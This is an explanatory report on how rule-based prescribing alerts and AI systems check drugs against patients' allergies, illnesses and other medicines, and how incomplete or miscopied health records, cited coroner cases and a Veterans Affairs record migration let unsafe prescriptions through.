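# Contraindication checking by AI systems: how missing allergies, illnesses and drugs lead to unsafe prescriptions

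## What a contraindication check is and what it depends on

A contraindication is a fact about a patient that makes a drug unsafe for them, such as an allergy, an illness, a pregnancy or another medicine. Someone should check the drug against these facts before the patient receives a prescription. Hospitals have used software for part of this check for more than twenty years. Language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to read and write ordinary language, are now doing some of it too.

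Suppose a doctor orders amoxicillin, a common antibiotic of the penicillin family, for a patient with a chest infection. Years ago penicillin made this patient's throat swell, and a specialist mentioned it in a letter. Somebody scanned the letter into the patient's electronic health record (the digital file of diagnoses, allergies, medicines, test results and notes), but nobody added the allergy to the record's allergy list. The hospital's software checks the order against only that list, so it finds no match and the order goes through.

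Glennis Connelly died in England in November 2022 at the age of 87. *Glennis Connelly* (Barkley, 2024), a coroner's report written to prevent further deaths, traced her kidney failure to Tazocin, an antibiotic that contains a penicillin. Tazocin had already injured her kidneys in October 2019 and January 2020, both times at Queen's Hospital Burton. Her family doctor's records and clinic letters mentioned the allergy, but the records at Queen's did not. The kidney team had made its entries at the Royal Derby Hospital, which belongs to the same hospital trust but uses a different electronic record, and allergies did not copy across. She was prescribed Tazocin a third time in September 2022.

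### The terms

An absolute contraindication rules the drug out, while a relative one means the prescriber has to weigh the risk against the benefit. MedlinePlus' *Contraindication*, a page on the US government's health information site, gives an example of each. Isotretinoin, an acne drug, causes birth defects, so a pregnant patient must not take it. A patient on the blood thinner warfarin should not normally take aspirin, which also thins the blood, but for some patients the benefit of taking both outweighs the risk.

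Drug labels do not follow this division neatly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates them, and its *Warnings and Precautions, Contraindications, and Boxed Warning Sections of Labeling* (2011) reserves the contraindications section for known hazards, not theoretical ones, whose risk clearly outweighs any possible benefit. Lesser risks go under warnings and precautions.

Some firm prohibitions also appear under warnings. A comorbidity is an illness the patient has besides the one being treated. Mononucleosis (glandular fever) is a comorbidity that matters for amoxicillin, because a high percentage of patients who have it develop a rash on the drug. FDA's *Highlights of Prescribing Information* for Amoxil, a brand of amoxicillin, tells prescribers under warnings not to give it to these patients, although the 2011 guidance advises against such wording in that section. Software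 that took its rules only from the contraindications section would miss mononucleosis.

A drug interaction occurs when one drug changes the effect or safety of another taken with it. The antibiotic clarithromycin can raise blood levels of the cholesterol drug simvastatin, and too much simvastatin can damage muscle. The UK government's *Simvastatin updated advice on drug interactions* therefore rules out taking the two together.

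Allergy and intolerance are easy to confuse. An allergy is an immune reaction, and a patient who has one must avoid the drug and its chemical relatives at any dose. An intolerance does not involve the immune system and usually depends on the dose, so a smaller dose or a different formulation may solve it. *Adverse drug reaction classification by health professionals* (Shakib, Caughey and colleagues, 2019) gives anaphylaxis (a sudden, life-threatening reaction) after Augmentin, which contains amoxicillin, as a clear example of allergy, and an upset stomach after the antibiotic erythromycin as an example of intolerance. An intolerance can also be serious enough to rule out a drug. The study's expert panel judged azathioprine, which suppresses the immune system, absolutely contraindicated for a patient whose bone marrow and liver it had harmed, although that reaction was an intolerance.

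In one questionnaire, 394 doctors, nurses, pharmacists and medical students correctly distinguished allergy from intolerance 59% of the time and chose the right level of contraindication 45% of the time. Hospital records also confuse the two. *Categorization of adverse drug reactions in electronic health records* examined 3,705 entries for intolerances such as nausea, diarrhoea and headache, and found that 54.9% were filed as allergies. A contraindication check that relies on those entries will treat the intolerances as allergies.

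Cross-reactivity is an allergic reaction to one drug in a patient allergic to a chemically related one. Penicillins and cephalosporins, two large families of antibiotics, share a core called the beta-lactam ring, and doctors used to assume that a patient allergic to one family would often react to the other. The German Society for Allergology and Clinical Immunology's *Guideline on diagnostic procedures for suspected hypersensitivity to beta-lactam antibiotics* attributes much of that belief to contamination, because production left traces of penicillin in cephalosporins until the mid-1980s. It attributes most true cross-reactions to the side chain, a smaller group of atoms attached to the core. Amoxicillin and the cephalosporin cefadroxil have the same side chain, so an allergy to one is a reason to avoid the other. *Cephalosporin allergy* (Stevenson, Klinken and colleagues, 2025) gives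 the same main explanation. The US *Sexually Transmitted Infections Treatment Guidelines, 2021* put cross-reactivity in penicillin-allergic patients at 1% to 8% for first- and second-generation cephalosporins and below 1% for the third generation.

### Three inputs and four kinds of system

Every contraindication check combines a drug order, facts about the patient and knowledge about drugs. For the patient with the old letter, the order is for amoxicillin, the relevant fact is that penicillin made their throat swell, and the drug knowledge is that amoxicillin is a penicillin. If any of the three is missing, the check can't produce a warning.

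Drug information can contain errors even when it comes from official sources. The summary at the front of the Amoxil label recommends reducing the dose in severe kidney impairment, but defines this as a filtration rate *greater* than 30 mL/min. The full text correctly gives it as less than 30. Sources can also disagree. FDA's label rules out amoxicillin after a serious reaction to any beta-lactam antibiotic. According to the German society, a patient who once reacted badly to cefazolin, a cephalosporin without the amino group found in amoxicillin's side chain, would face much less risk from amoxicillin. Checks built on these two documents could give opposite answers about the same patient, even if both worked correctly.

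Four kinds of system appear in what follows, and they differ mostly in where the patient's facts come from.

Rule-based alerts are the oldest kind of contraindication check. *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety* (Holmgren and Bates, 2021) describes how the ordering software combines data from the patient's record with a drug reference database and shows a warning when, for example, the order matches a documented allergy. The match generally needs a coded entry (a standard identifier), so a sentence in a scanned letter does not trigger a warning.

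A language model can instead review the record as text, including old letters, if someone has included them in its input. Its knowledge of drugs comes from its training, sometimes supplemented with passages from drug labels.

A conversational assistant answers typed questions from a patient or clinician. Often it has no patient record, so it has only the information that the person volunteers or gives in answer to its questions.

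An AI system that renews prescriptions handles requests for more of a medicine the patient already takes. It may approve a renewal without a clinician reviewing the request first, which removes one chance to catch a contraindication the system missed.

### Five steps

For any of these systems to prevent an error, five things have to happen in turn:

1. Somebody records the fact.
2. The fact reaches the system doing the check.
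3. The system uses it.
4. The system recognises that the fact makes this drug dangerous.
5. Somebody, or the system itself, acts on the warning.

Recording can fail because nobody asked the patient, or because somebody wrote down the wrong answer. Community Pharmacy England's *National Patient Safety Alert* describes a patient with a known penicillin allergy whose family doctor's record listed an allergy to penicillamine, an unrelated drug with a similar name. The patient was then prescribed penicillin. In the other incidents behind the alert, staff noticed the mistake before it did serious harm.

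Connelly's allergy was on record but did not reach the hospital's own file. Staff treating Margaret McNaughton could have looked hers up. According to another coroner's report, *Margaret McNaughton* (Lees, 2025), her penicillin allergy had been entered on the hospital's web portal in May 2023 and was also in her family doctor's records, which could be opened through the same portal. Her admission record listed "no known drug allergies". A doctor who had neither seen her nor spoken to her prescribed co-amoxiclav, which contains amoxicillin, and there was no evidence that the doctor had opened the portal. Her heart stopped within 25 minutes of the dose. Staff resuscitated her, but she died eleven days later. A language model fails at the same step when it recommends penicillin even though the allergy is in its input.

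Recognising the danger takes drug knowledge, which people sometimes lack too. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can cause Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe and sometimes fatal skin reaction. In the questionnaire by Shakib and colleagues, 48 of the 394 respondents did not rate the drug as absolutely contraindicated for a patient who had already had this reaction to it.

A check also depends on someone acting on the warning. In *Stephen Cassidy*, Fox (2023) reported on a man with a broken hip and an allergy to the antibiotic ceftriaxone. The ambulance crew found the allergy in his Summary Care Record, a shared electronic record, and included it in their notes, which the hospital scanned. An emergency nurse also noted the allergy, but nothing further happened. The next day he was given ceftriaxone as his anaesthetic began, and he died of the reaction. The nurse knew of the allergy and failed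 to act on it, but the surgeons and the anaesthetist did not know of it and could not open the Summary Care Record. Which step failed therefore depends on whose check is being examined, and the same is true when the checker is software.

The chance of preventing the error is the product of five conditional probabilities, each being the chance of passing a step *given* that all the earlier ones went well:

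P(error prevented) = P(recorded) × P(reaches the system) × P(used) × P(recognised) × P(acted on)

Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose the record contains the fact for 85% of the patients who have the contraindication, and that the later steps succeed 95%, 90%, 90% and 80% of the time. Then:

0.85 × 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.90 × 0.80 ≈ 0.52

Nearly half the errors get through, even though each step performs respectably. Perfect drug knowledge would raise recognition from 0.90 to 1, but the share of errors caught would rise only to about 0.58. If every step after recording were perfect, the share would be 0.85, because no later step can recover a fact that nobody wrote down. A model's excellent score on a pharmacology exam, which mostly tests recognition, is therefore fairly weak evidence of how many patients it would protect.

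The formula is exact only if each number is conditional on the steps before it. Multiplying success rates from separate studies gives at best a rough estimate, because the patients differ between studies and one badly kept record can cause failures at several steps.

The invented example also leaves out asking the patient, which can uncover facts missing from the record. FDA's amoxicillin label calls for "careful inquiry" about earlier allergic reactions before treatment starts. If questions uncovered half of the unrecorded facts in the example, the first number would rise from 0.85 to 0.925 and the total to about 0.57, almost as large a gain as perfect drug knowledge would bring. But patients do not always know or mention the relevant facts. McNaughton reportedly told both the paramedics and the triage nurse that she had no drug allergies. Cassidy seems not to have known about his allergy,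 probably because the earlier reaction happened while he had encephalitis, an inflammation of the brain. The record was the better source in both cases, but a patient whose allergy list is empty may well be a better source than the record.

### Sensitivity and specificity

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a check separates unsafe orders from safe ones. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe orders that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe orders that it leaves unflagged. Neither is much use alone. Suppose, for example, that doctors write 1,000 orders, of which 50 are unsafe.

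| Check | Unsafe orders flagged (of 50) | Safe orders flagged (of 950) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags everything | 50 | 950 | 100% | 0% |
| Flags nothing | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Flags selectively | 45 | 95 | 90% | 90% |

The check that flags every order misses no unsafe ones, but it is useless because a doctor learns nothing from its warnings. A flagged order has a 5% chance of being unsafe, the same as before it was flagged. With the selective check, about one flag in three is correct (45 of 140), so its warnings are worth stopping for.

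Holmgren and Bates used results from an assessment in which US hospitals enter simulated orders, modelled on real cases of harm, into their own software. The main score is the share of dangerous orders that produce an alert, which measures sensitivity. A hospital could score 100% by setting its software to warn about every order, so the test also includes harmless control orders and disqualifies any hospital that reports alerts on too many of them.

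Too many false alarms also weaken the last of the five steps. *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking* (Légat, Van Laere and colleagues, 2018) reviewed 69 articles and found that clinicians override up to 90% of drug-allergy alerts, largely because the alerts are unspecific. Most of those overrides are probably sensible, since the one study in the review that followed outcomes found that overridden allergy alerts seldom led to harm. But clinicians who get used to overriding false alarms can start to override true ones too. In the invented chain, a system that warns more readily might recognise every danger, while its users, tired of warnings, heed only half of the true ones instead of 80%. The share of errors prevented would then fall from 0.52 to about 0.36.

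## Missing records: "no allergy" and "no allergy recorded"

A patient's allergy list can be empty because somebody asked and the patient has no allergies, or because nobody asked. Prescribing software usually gives no warning in either case. If nobody asked about an allergy, both simple rules and language models miss it at the first of the five steps.

### Present, absent and unknown

For any single fact, such as a penicillin allergy, a record can list the fact as present, list it as absent, or contain nothing about it. The patient either has the allergy or does not, which gives six combinations:

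| Record | Patient has the allergy | Patient does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy listed | Correct warning | False warning |
| "No known allergies" listed | No warning, and false reassurance | Correctly no warning |
| Nothing listed | No warning | No warning, but only by luck |

Margaret McNaughton's admission record, with its "no known drug allergies", belongs in the middle row, and the invented patient with the scanned letter belongs in the bottom row. In both cases somebody had known about the allergy. *Quality of Drug Allergy Documentation in a Resource-Limited Paper-Based Hospital in Pakistan* likewise notes that clinicians can understand a patient's reaction well and still record it vaguely or not at all.

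Computer scientists use the term "closed-world assumption" for treating whatever is missing from a database as false. The assumption is safe for an airline timetable, because the airline lists every flight it runs. Nobody guarantees that an allergy list is complete, but a rule that warns only when it finds a match still treats any unlisted allergy as absent, probably without anyone having decided that it should.

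How often the assumption misleads depends on how common the condition is and how completely clinicians record it. Let *p* be the share of patients who have the condition, and *c* the share of those patients whose record lists it. If the record contains no false entries, then among patients with nothing recorded:

P(truly absent | nothing recorded) = (1 − p) / [(1 − p) + p(1 − c)]

Suppose clinicians record a condition for half of the patients who have it. If 80% of patients have the condition, only a third of those with an empty record are free of it (0.2 / 0.6). If 1% have it, 99.5% of those with an empty record are free of it. Even then, the check misses half of the patients who have the condition.

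*Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity* reports measured values of this probability for heart-failure patients in emergency care. Of the patients whose problem list (the part of the record for current and past illnesses) didn't include high blood pressure, only 33.3% were actually free of it. For obesity the figure was 65.3%. Both conditions are very common, so these low values are what the formula would predict. The figure was above 90% for 32 of the 37 disease groups. On average, the list missed 1.7 disease groups per patient.

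HL7 FHIR, a widely used standard for exchanging health data, lets systems record the three states separately. A clinician who asked and found no allergies can enter an allergy record coded "no known allergy". An empty list can include a coded reason, such as "nil known", "not asked" or "unavailable". If testing disproves an allergy, the entry can stay in the record with the status "refuted", so the next doctor sees that somebody checked.

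All of this helps only if the software at both ends uses it. If a program requests a patient's allergy entries, receives none, and prints "Allergies: none" at the top of a summary, it has turned missing information into a statement that the patient has no allergies. A language model that receives the summary can't tell whether anyone asked the patient about allergies. The date of an entry matters too, because a patient whose "no known allergies" was correct when recorded can later have a first reaction.

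### Allergy lists

*Identifying and Reconciling Patients' Allergy Information Within the Electronic Health Record*, by Vallamkonda, Ortega and colleagues, examined the records of 1,588,979 patients who visited Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area network of hospitals and clinics, in 2018. Of these, 718,315 had at least one active allergy entry. The researchers compared the allergy lists with allergy information in typed comments, laboratory results, allergy tests, and drug orders that a clinician had stopped because of a reaction. By their methods, 37.1% of the patients with an allergy entry had a record that needed correcting.

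Many entries named a drug but not the reaction it caused. The paper reports that about half of the entries lacked reaction information but that only 19.6% lacked a coded reaction, and these figures are hard to reconcile. Software can't distinguish anaphylaxis from an upset stomach if the entry names only the drug.

In about a quarter of the entries, clinicians had typed a reaction into the comment box, which the alert software could not process. This may be partly because the menu of coded reactions offered "swelling" but not "lip swelling" or "facial swelling". Swelling of the face, lips, tongue or throat can be a sign of a dangerous allergy, and each appeared in roughly 4,000 to 4,600 comments. Reactions typed in comments also limit attempts to reduce false alarms. If a hospital silences alerts for reactions coded as stomach upset, it will also silence them for a patient whose entry has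 "GI upset" in the coded field and "hives" in the comment.

Some allergies never reached the allergy list. The researchers reviewed 137 orders for ACE inhibitors, a family of blood pressure drugs, that clinicians had stopped with the reason "allergic response". In 47 of these cases, nobody had added the drug to the allergy list. The same was true of 31 out of 174 orders for sulfa antibiotics. In these cases, clinicians had entered the reaction only as a reason for stopping the order, which a later allergy check would not cover. The true number of gaps is higher, because this kind of study can find a missing allergy only if it left a trace elsewhere in the same record.

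*Discrepancies and Quality of Medication Allergy Documentation Between Primary Care and Hospital* (Bakor and Ramírez, 2026) compares the records that La Paz University Hospital in Madrid and the region's primary care clinics held on 223 patients with a documented drug allergy. The two systems do not synchronise allergies automatically. Only the hospital system listed an allergy for 94 patients, only the primary care system did for 36, and for 5 the allergy appeared only in free-text notes. Both systems listed an allergy for the remaining 88, but for 12 of them they named entirely different drugs. A check that used only the hospital's list would have had no allergy to match for 18% of the 223 patients, and one that used only the primary care list would have had none for 44%. One patient went into anaphylactic shock after receiving amoxicillin, because nobody had entered the allergy in the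 electronic record and so no alert appeared.

Bakor and Ramírez also report that the two systems agreed less often than chance would predict (a Cohen's kappa of −0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The plain counts are better evidence than this kappa, which makes the disagreement look worse than it is. The study included only patients with an allergy on record somewhere, so the systems had almost no opportunity to agree that a patient had none.

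### Problem lists

A check for drugs that are unsafe in a particular illness usually relies on the problem list. In *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention*, Wright, Schreiber and colleagues (2023) summarise their earlier measurements of problem list completeness in one US hospital network. Completeness is the share of patients with a disease whose problem list includes it.

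| Disease | Completeness of the problem list |
|---|---|
| Kidney insufficiency or failure | 4.7% |
| High blood pressure | 50.7% |
| Diabetes | 61.9% |
| Breast cancer | 78.5% |

The lowest figure is for kidney disease, one of the most important illnesses for a drug check because the kidneys clear many drugs from the body. *First-time diagnosis and referral practices for individuals with CKD* reports even worse results from Japan. Among clinic patients who met the criteria for chronic kidney disease, 98.4% had no diagnosis code for it 90 days later, and 96.9% still had none after a year. Codes were missing more often in the early stages of the disease, when fewer drugs are contraindicated, so these figures somewhat overstate the danger.

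Software can easily detect kidney disease from a routine blood test of kidney function, even if nobody has entered the diagnosis in the problem list. Epilepsy and past stomach ulcers also rule out certain drugs, but no comparable test result identifies them.

Completeness also varies widely between hospitals. Among patients whose laboratory results indicated diabetes, the share with diabetes on their problem list ranged from 60.2% to 99.4% across ten institutions. The same checking software could therefore work well at one hospital and poorly at another. Wright's group had earlier observed and interviewed 63 clinicians to find out why problem lists become incomplete. Clinicians who found a list incomplete stopped updating it, which made it less complete and led others to stop updating it too.

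### Medicine lists

Researchers test a hospital's medicine records by comparing them with patient interviews or several other sources. They call an accidental difference an unintended discrepancy. The best-known study, *Unintended medication discrepancies at the time of hospital admission* (Cornish, Knowles and colleagues, 2005), enrolled 151 newly admitted patients who took at least four regular medicines. Of these patients, 53.6% had at least one unintended discrepancy in their admission orders. The most common error was leaving out a medicine the patient regularly used, which accounted for 46.4% of discrepancies. The researchers judged that 38.6% of the discrepancies could cause moderate to severe discomfort or make the patient's condition worse.

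Newer studies suggest the problem persists. *Unintended medication discrepancies across key stages of the in-hospital medication process* examined patients in one hospital on two days in November 2023 and found 449 discrepancies in 215 patients. Of the 206 that arose at admission, 104 remained in the discharge letter. The next doctor may copy from that letter, so an error made at admission can continue after the patient leaves the hospital. *Unintentional medication discrepancies at care transitions* followed critically ill older adults and found that 35% had a discrepancy at admission. Of all the discrepancies found during their stay, 96% were omissions. Blood thinners, which interact with many other drugs, were among the drug groups most often involved.

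How much is missing from a medication history depends on who takes it. In *The Role of the Clinical Pharmacist in Hospital Admission Medication Reconciliation*, physicians recorded 189 medicines for 65 patients, and pharmacists recorded 334 for the same patients. If the pharmacists' lists were complete, which is doubtful, the physicians had recorded 57% of the medicines the patients took. An interaction check run on the physicians' lists could not have warned about drugs missing from those lists.

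A hospital's medication list is probably most reliable for drugs its own doctors prescribed. A prescription from a private specialist or an online clinic gets onto the list only if the two systems exchange data or the patient mentions it. Medicines bought without a prescription are even harder to capture, since there may be no prescriber's record to exchange. Ibuprofen, a common painkiller, raises the risk of bleeding in someone who takes warfarin. St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, speeds up the breakdown of many drugs, including the contraceptive pill. Patients often don't think of these products as medicines, so they may not mention them when asked about "your medications".

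### Facts lost between systems: the Veterans Affairs case

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs a national network of hospitals for veterans. *Electronic Health Record Modernization Caused Pharmacy-Related Patient Safety Issues Nationally* (VA OIG, 2024), a report by the department's inspector general, describes how correct information became wrong as it moved from one record system to another.

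In October 2020 VA began to replace its old record system with one from Cerner (now Oracle Health). By 2023 five sites used the new system, while 166 medical centres still used the old one. VA gives every medicine an identifying number. When a doctor at a new-system site prescribes a drug, the system sends the drug's number to a shared database. If the patient later visits an old-system hospital, the ordering software there retrieves the number and checks new orders against it.

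A coding error by Oracle Health attached wrong numbers to some prescriptions as they were sent. It occurred when the VA's mail-order pharmacy, which fills about 80% of outpatient prescriptions, processed a prescription together with at least one other. The patients received the right medicines and the new system's own records stayed correct, but the copy that other hospitals used was wrong.

Staff discovered the error on 31 March 2023, when a doctor at a hospital using the old system was warned of an interaction between two drugs that do not interact. By then the new system had been sending wrong numbers for more than two years. Besides causing false warnings, a wrong number can prevent a true one, and staff would see no sign that it was missing.

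Oracle Health fixed the fault within a week, but the fix did not correct the numbers already in the database. About 120,000 patients had incorrect data. About 67,000 of them had received care and prescriptions at old-system hospitals, and VA did not know whether any had been harmed. In November 2023 VA's pharmacy council withdrew its request for corrected data and chose to let the faulty entries expire. They would all expire by April 2024 because VA prescriptions last at most a year.

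The investigation also found faults that lost, duplicated or altered information about medicines and allergies. Some allergy warnings failed to appear, and others appeared for the wrong drug. VA could not work out which patients these faults affected, so it classed as "at risk" everyone who had a prescription or an allergy recorded at a site using the new system. This group included roughly 250,000 people, of whom about 190,000 had a prescription, 126,000 had an allergy and 68,000 had both. It is not known how many of them actually had incorrect data.

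Oracle Health had tested the connection before use. The test plan covered sending the data to the shared database, but not checking whether the data was still accurate when a hospital on the old system retrieved it.

In one patient's case, staff as well as software missed the gap. A brain injury had left the patient, a veteran, unable to produce enough cortisol, a hormone the body needs to cope with stress, so they took prednisone daily to replace it. Before the patient entered a residential programme at an old-system site in spring 2023, a pharmacist reviewed the medicines with them, but the latest prednisone prescription was missing from the data. The patient's spouse, who helped with medicines and memory, did not take part. On the day of admission a nurse practitioner reviewed the list again, and the patient answered some questions with "I don't know". Prednisone looked like a course that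 had ended months earlier, so nobody ordered it. On the fifth day the patient became faint and confused, told a nurse about needing prednisone for life, and found the prescription on a phone. An emergency room supplied the drug that evening. The error here was failing to give a drug the patient needed, but the same missing entry would also have hidden prednisone from an interaction check.

VA told doctors at the old-system hospitals to check such patients' medicines by hand, although some veterans take 10 to 20 or more. It did not confirm that staff received or followed the instruction. In November 2024, VA OIG closed its recommendation on notifying patients, and in May 2025 it closed the one on making doctors aware. VA paused the rollout in April 2023 and announced in December 2024 that it would resume, according to *VA Making Incremental Improvements in New System* (2025), a report by GAO,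 the auditors of the US Congress.

### False penicillin labels

Records also contain allergies that patients do not have. Penicillin is the main example. Most people with a recorded penicillin allergy tolerate the drug when an allergist tests them. Some had a childhood rash from an infection, some had a side effect such as nausea, and some had a true allergy that faded over the years. Bakor and Ramírez cite a 2026 European guideline that recommends clinicians assess such allergy labels in a structured way and remove the incorrect ones.

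If nine in ten labels are false, so are nine in ten of the warnings they trigger, even if the software matches every order perfectly. Avoiding penicillin because of these warnings clearly has risks. *MIMIC-Note-Extract* (Schwethelm, Kuntzer and colleagues, 2026) cites two large cohort studies in which patients with a penicillin label had more infections with MRSA, a bacterium resistant to many antibiotics, and with *C. difficile*, which causes severe diarrhoea. This is partly because doctors give these patients broad-spectrum antibiotics, which kill many kinds of bacteria and encourage resistant ones. Observational studies cannot fully separate the effect of the label from the effect of being ill more often, since people who take a lot of antibiotics have more chances to acquire a label, but the mechanism is plausible.

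Ignoring the labels would be worse, because some are true and a patient can die from a single dose. Testing can settle the question, but the result has to stay in the record. At Mass General Brigham, Vallamkonda and colleagues found 737 patients with an order for a penicillin challenge, a test in which the patient takes the drug under supervision. In 55 cases, the allergy was removed from the record and later re-entered. The researchers judged 36 of those re-entries unjustified. Eleven of those 36 patients had taken a penicillin since the test, and only two reported any problems, which were digestive. The test results were in free text, and nothing alerted a clinician who re-entered a disproved allergy. Deleting the entry had left the allergy list with nothing about penicillin, as if the patient had never been tested. A "refuted" status like the one in FHIR would have kept the result visible.

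### Repairing the record

The oldest remedy is medication reconciliation, in which a clinician compares the recorded list with what the patient reports taking. It works better when pharmacists do it. *Impact of Partnered Pharmacist Medication Charting (PPMC) on Medication Discrepancies and Errors* evaluated an emergency department scheme in which a pharmacist and a doctor drew up the medicine chart together. The median number of discrepancies per patient was 0, against 1 in the comparison groups. A panel judged about 64% of the discrepancies it reviewed from the scheme to be unintended errors, so the scheme reduced errors but did not eliminate them. Reconciliation also takes staff time and depends on what the patient can remember, as the prednisone case showed.

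Software can also infer a missing illness from other data. A patient who takes the diabetes drug metformin and has an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar) of 9.2% almost certainly has diabetes, even if the problem list omits it. Wright and colleagues built such rules for 12 heart, lung and blood diseases and tested them in a randomised trial at four US health systems. The software showed clinicians in one group a suggestion to add the missing illness, and for the other group it logged the suggestion without showing it.

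Clinicians who saw the suggestions added the illness in 22.1% of 288,832 cases, compared with 2.3% in the other group, so more than three-quarters of the gaps remained even with the suggestions. The rate was 32.6% for high cholesterol but only 9.3% for a past heart attack, which rules out triptan drugs for migraine. The trial found no significant improvement in quality of care at the one site that measured it. The measures covered things like cholesterol testing and blood pressure control but not contraindicated prescriptions, so it is still unknown whether fuller problem lists prevent those.

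A checking system could instead use the inferred illness without waiting for a clinician to accept it. This would avoid the 22% bottleneck but would cause a false alarm whenever the inference is wrong. Wright's group designed its rules to keep wrong suggestions rare, and accepted that the rules would therefore miss some patients.

Language models help most directly by extracting facts from notes. Schwethelm and colleagues converted 300,720 discharge summaries into tables, using *MIMIC-IV-Note*, a public research collection from a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess. The resulting table lists at least one allergen for 169,595 admissions, whereas billing codes in the existing data recorded an allergy for only 2,211. Hospitals use billing codes to get paid and have little reason to code an allergy, and the public dataset has no table of the hospital's own allergy list. The comparison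 therefore shows how much the notes add for researchers, but not how many allergies the hospital's alerts were missing.

The language model's part was also small, since simple text rules handled 99.1% of the allergy sections and Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, handled the irregular remainder. Three doctors checked a sample of the model's work and found 99.8% of the items correct, with no omissions and two invented entries among 1,488 judgements. They did not check the rules' output, so the 99.8% applies only to the small share that the model extracted. Past illnesses were harder to extract, with 95.2% of individual items correct but only 72.8% of patient histories correct throughout. The lower figure matters because a single missing illness can be the one that makes a particular drug unsafe.

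The pipeline took allergies only from the allergy section of each summary. If a doctor mentioned a reaction in the narrative of the hospital stay, it remained ordinary text, and a scanned letter from another clinic would not be included at all. The table's key fields name the allergen but not the reaction, so they don't distinguish anaphylaxis from nausea.

Users of such a table can also easily bring back the closed-world assumption by counting every admission without a listed allergen as allergy-free. Of the 296,378 admissions with text in the allergy section, about 127,000 have no listed allergen, and most of those sections presumably read "no known allergies". In another 4,342 admissions, the section was empty. Counting both groups as allergy-free merges them, but the dataset includes the original text of each section, so users can still tell them apart.

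All of these repairs rely on a memory, a test result, a prescription or a sentence in a note. Asking Stephen Cassidy would probably not have helped, but his shared record contained the allergy. Neither source is available when a patient has forgotten a childhood reaction that nobody wrote down, or when someone who has taken a herbal remedy arrives unconscious and alone. Software cannot recover these facts, so the most accurate entry for them is "unknown".

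## Rule-based prescribing alerts: what they match and what they miss

Suppose a nurse finds the old letter about the swollen throat and adds penicillin to the patient's allergy list. The hospital's software should now show a warning to the next doctor who orders amoxicillin. Whether it does depends on how the hospital has set up the software and on a series of look-ups in a medication knowledge base, a database of drug rules that most US hospitals buy from a specialist company and connect to their record system.

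### From allergy entry to warning

The software starts from the coded entry, which the nurse picks from a standard vocabulary. The studies that Légat and colleagues reviewed describe five vocabularies for allergies, none generally accepted as the standard. One comparison found that RxNorm, a US vocabulary of drug names, covered the most drug allergens. Only SNOMED CT, a general medical vocabulary, had a code for not knowing whether a patient has allergies.

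Staff often give the software little allergy information. At one district general hospital in the review, they had partly completed 114 of 117 allergy boxes and left the other three blank. A 1997 estimate attributes 12.1% of potentially harmful medication errors to incomplete or incorrect allergy documentation. Coding allergies does not guarantee an improvement. One study found no significant difference between coded allergies and written notes in the risk of a patient being prescribed a drug they might react to. The codes came from ICD, a classification of diseases, so the researchers had to link its categories to individual drugs.

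Next, the software breaks the ordered product down into its ingredients and compares each one with the allergy entry, so it can recognise that Tazocin contains a penicillin even though the name doesn't show it. The ingredients may include inactive ones, such as dyes and fillers, which cause many pointless warnings. One hospital team reduced its allergy alerts by switching off the ones for inactive ingredients.

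For the patient with the old letter, the allergy entry is "penicillin" and the order is for amoxicillin. These are different substances, so comparing ingredients wouldn't match them. The alert system matches them using a table of drug classes that lists amoxicillin as a penicillin.

Another table covers cross-reactivity between drug classes. If the doctor orders the cephalosporin cefadroxil instead, a table based on the ring that penicillins and cephalosporins share will produce a warning, as it will for every other cephalosporin. A table based on side chains would be more selective, but using it requires knowing which penicillin caused the reaction, and the nurse's entry doesn't specify one. Légat and colleagues say that many systems warn about all possible cross-reactions, and suggest grading each warning by how likely the reaction is.

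The software then applies the hospital's filters. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product as designed* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) describes the options in Medi-Span, a widely sold knowledge base. A hospital can limit allergy warnings to the individual drug, extend them to its class, or also include related classes. The narrowest setting would probably remove the amoxicillin warning for this patient, because the match came from the class table.

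A warning that passes the filters appears on the screen as a window that the doctor has to close, a note beside the order, or a "hard stop" that blocks the order.

More complex systems also use the patient's history, such as a record that the patient has since taken amoxicillin without trouble or had a negative allergy test. Légat and colleagues found few studies of whether any of this prevents errors. In one, prescribing errors involving allergies fell from 833 to 109 after several hospitals introduced an integrated system. In another, a department with computerised ordering made fewer prescribing errors overall than one with handwritten orders, but not significantly fewer involving allergies.

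### Interaction alerts

For an interaction alert, the software pairs the new order with each of the patient's other medicines and looks up each pair in an interaction table. A new order for a patient who already takes ten medicines therefore requires ten look-ups.

A match does not always produce a warning. Each pair in the table has ratings for severity and strength of evidence, and a code for what the prescriber should do. In Medi-Span, a hospital sets a minimum for each of the three, and pairs below a minimum do not trigger a warning.

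Hospitals must judge how serious an interaction should be before the software displays a warning. The Leapfrog Group, a US nonprofit that rates hospitals on safety, distinguishes two levels of interaction in its *Guidance for the 2025 Leapfrog CPOE Evaluation Tool* (2025). (CPOE stands for computerised physician order entry, the software in which doctors order drugs.) Level 1 pairs are contraindicated because the risk outweighs the benefit. For example, taking simvastatin with the antifungal itraconazole can cause severe muscle damage. Level 2 pairs are dangerous only if nobody takes precautions. The antibiotic levofloxacin strengthens the effect of warfarin, but a doctor can prescribe both and test the patient's clotting more often. If a hospital displays only Level 1 warnings, its doctors avoid many interruptions but must remember the extra clotting tests without a reminder.

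Some experts have proposed very short lists. *A concise drug alerting rule set for Chinese hospitals* cites one with 15 high-severity drug pairs, drawn from several commercial knowledge bases. It also describes SFINX, a Swedish and Finnish database that grades interactions from A to D so that hospitals can choose a threshold. Leapfrog recommends hard stops for very few combinations. One is the migraine drug sumatriptan with monoamine oxidase inhibitors, a class of antidepressants, where no benefit outweighs the risk.

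### Drug-illness alerts

Propranolol, a heart drug, can trigger asthma attacks. To warn of this, the software first looks up the illnesses that rule the drug out and finds asthma. It then needs a list of the diagnosis codes that count as asthma, which it compares with the codes on the patient's problem list. If any match, the alert goes through the same filters and display settings as other alerts.

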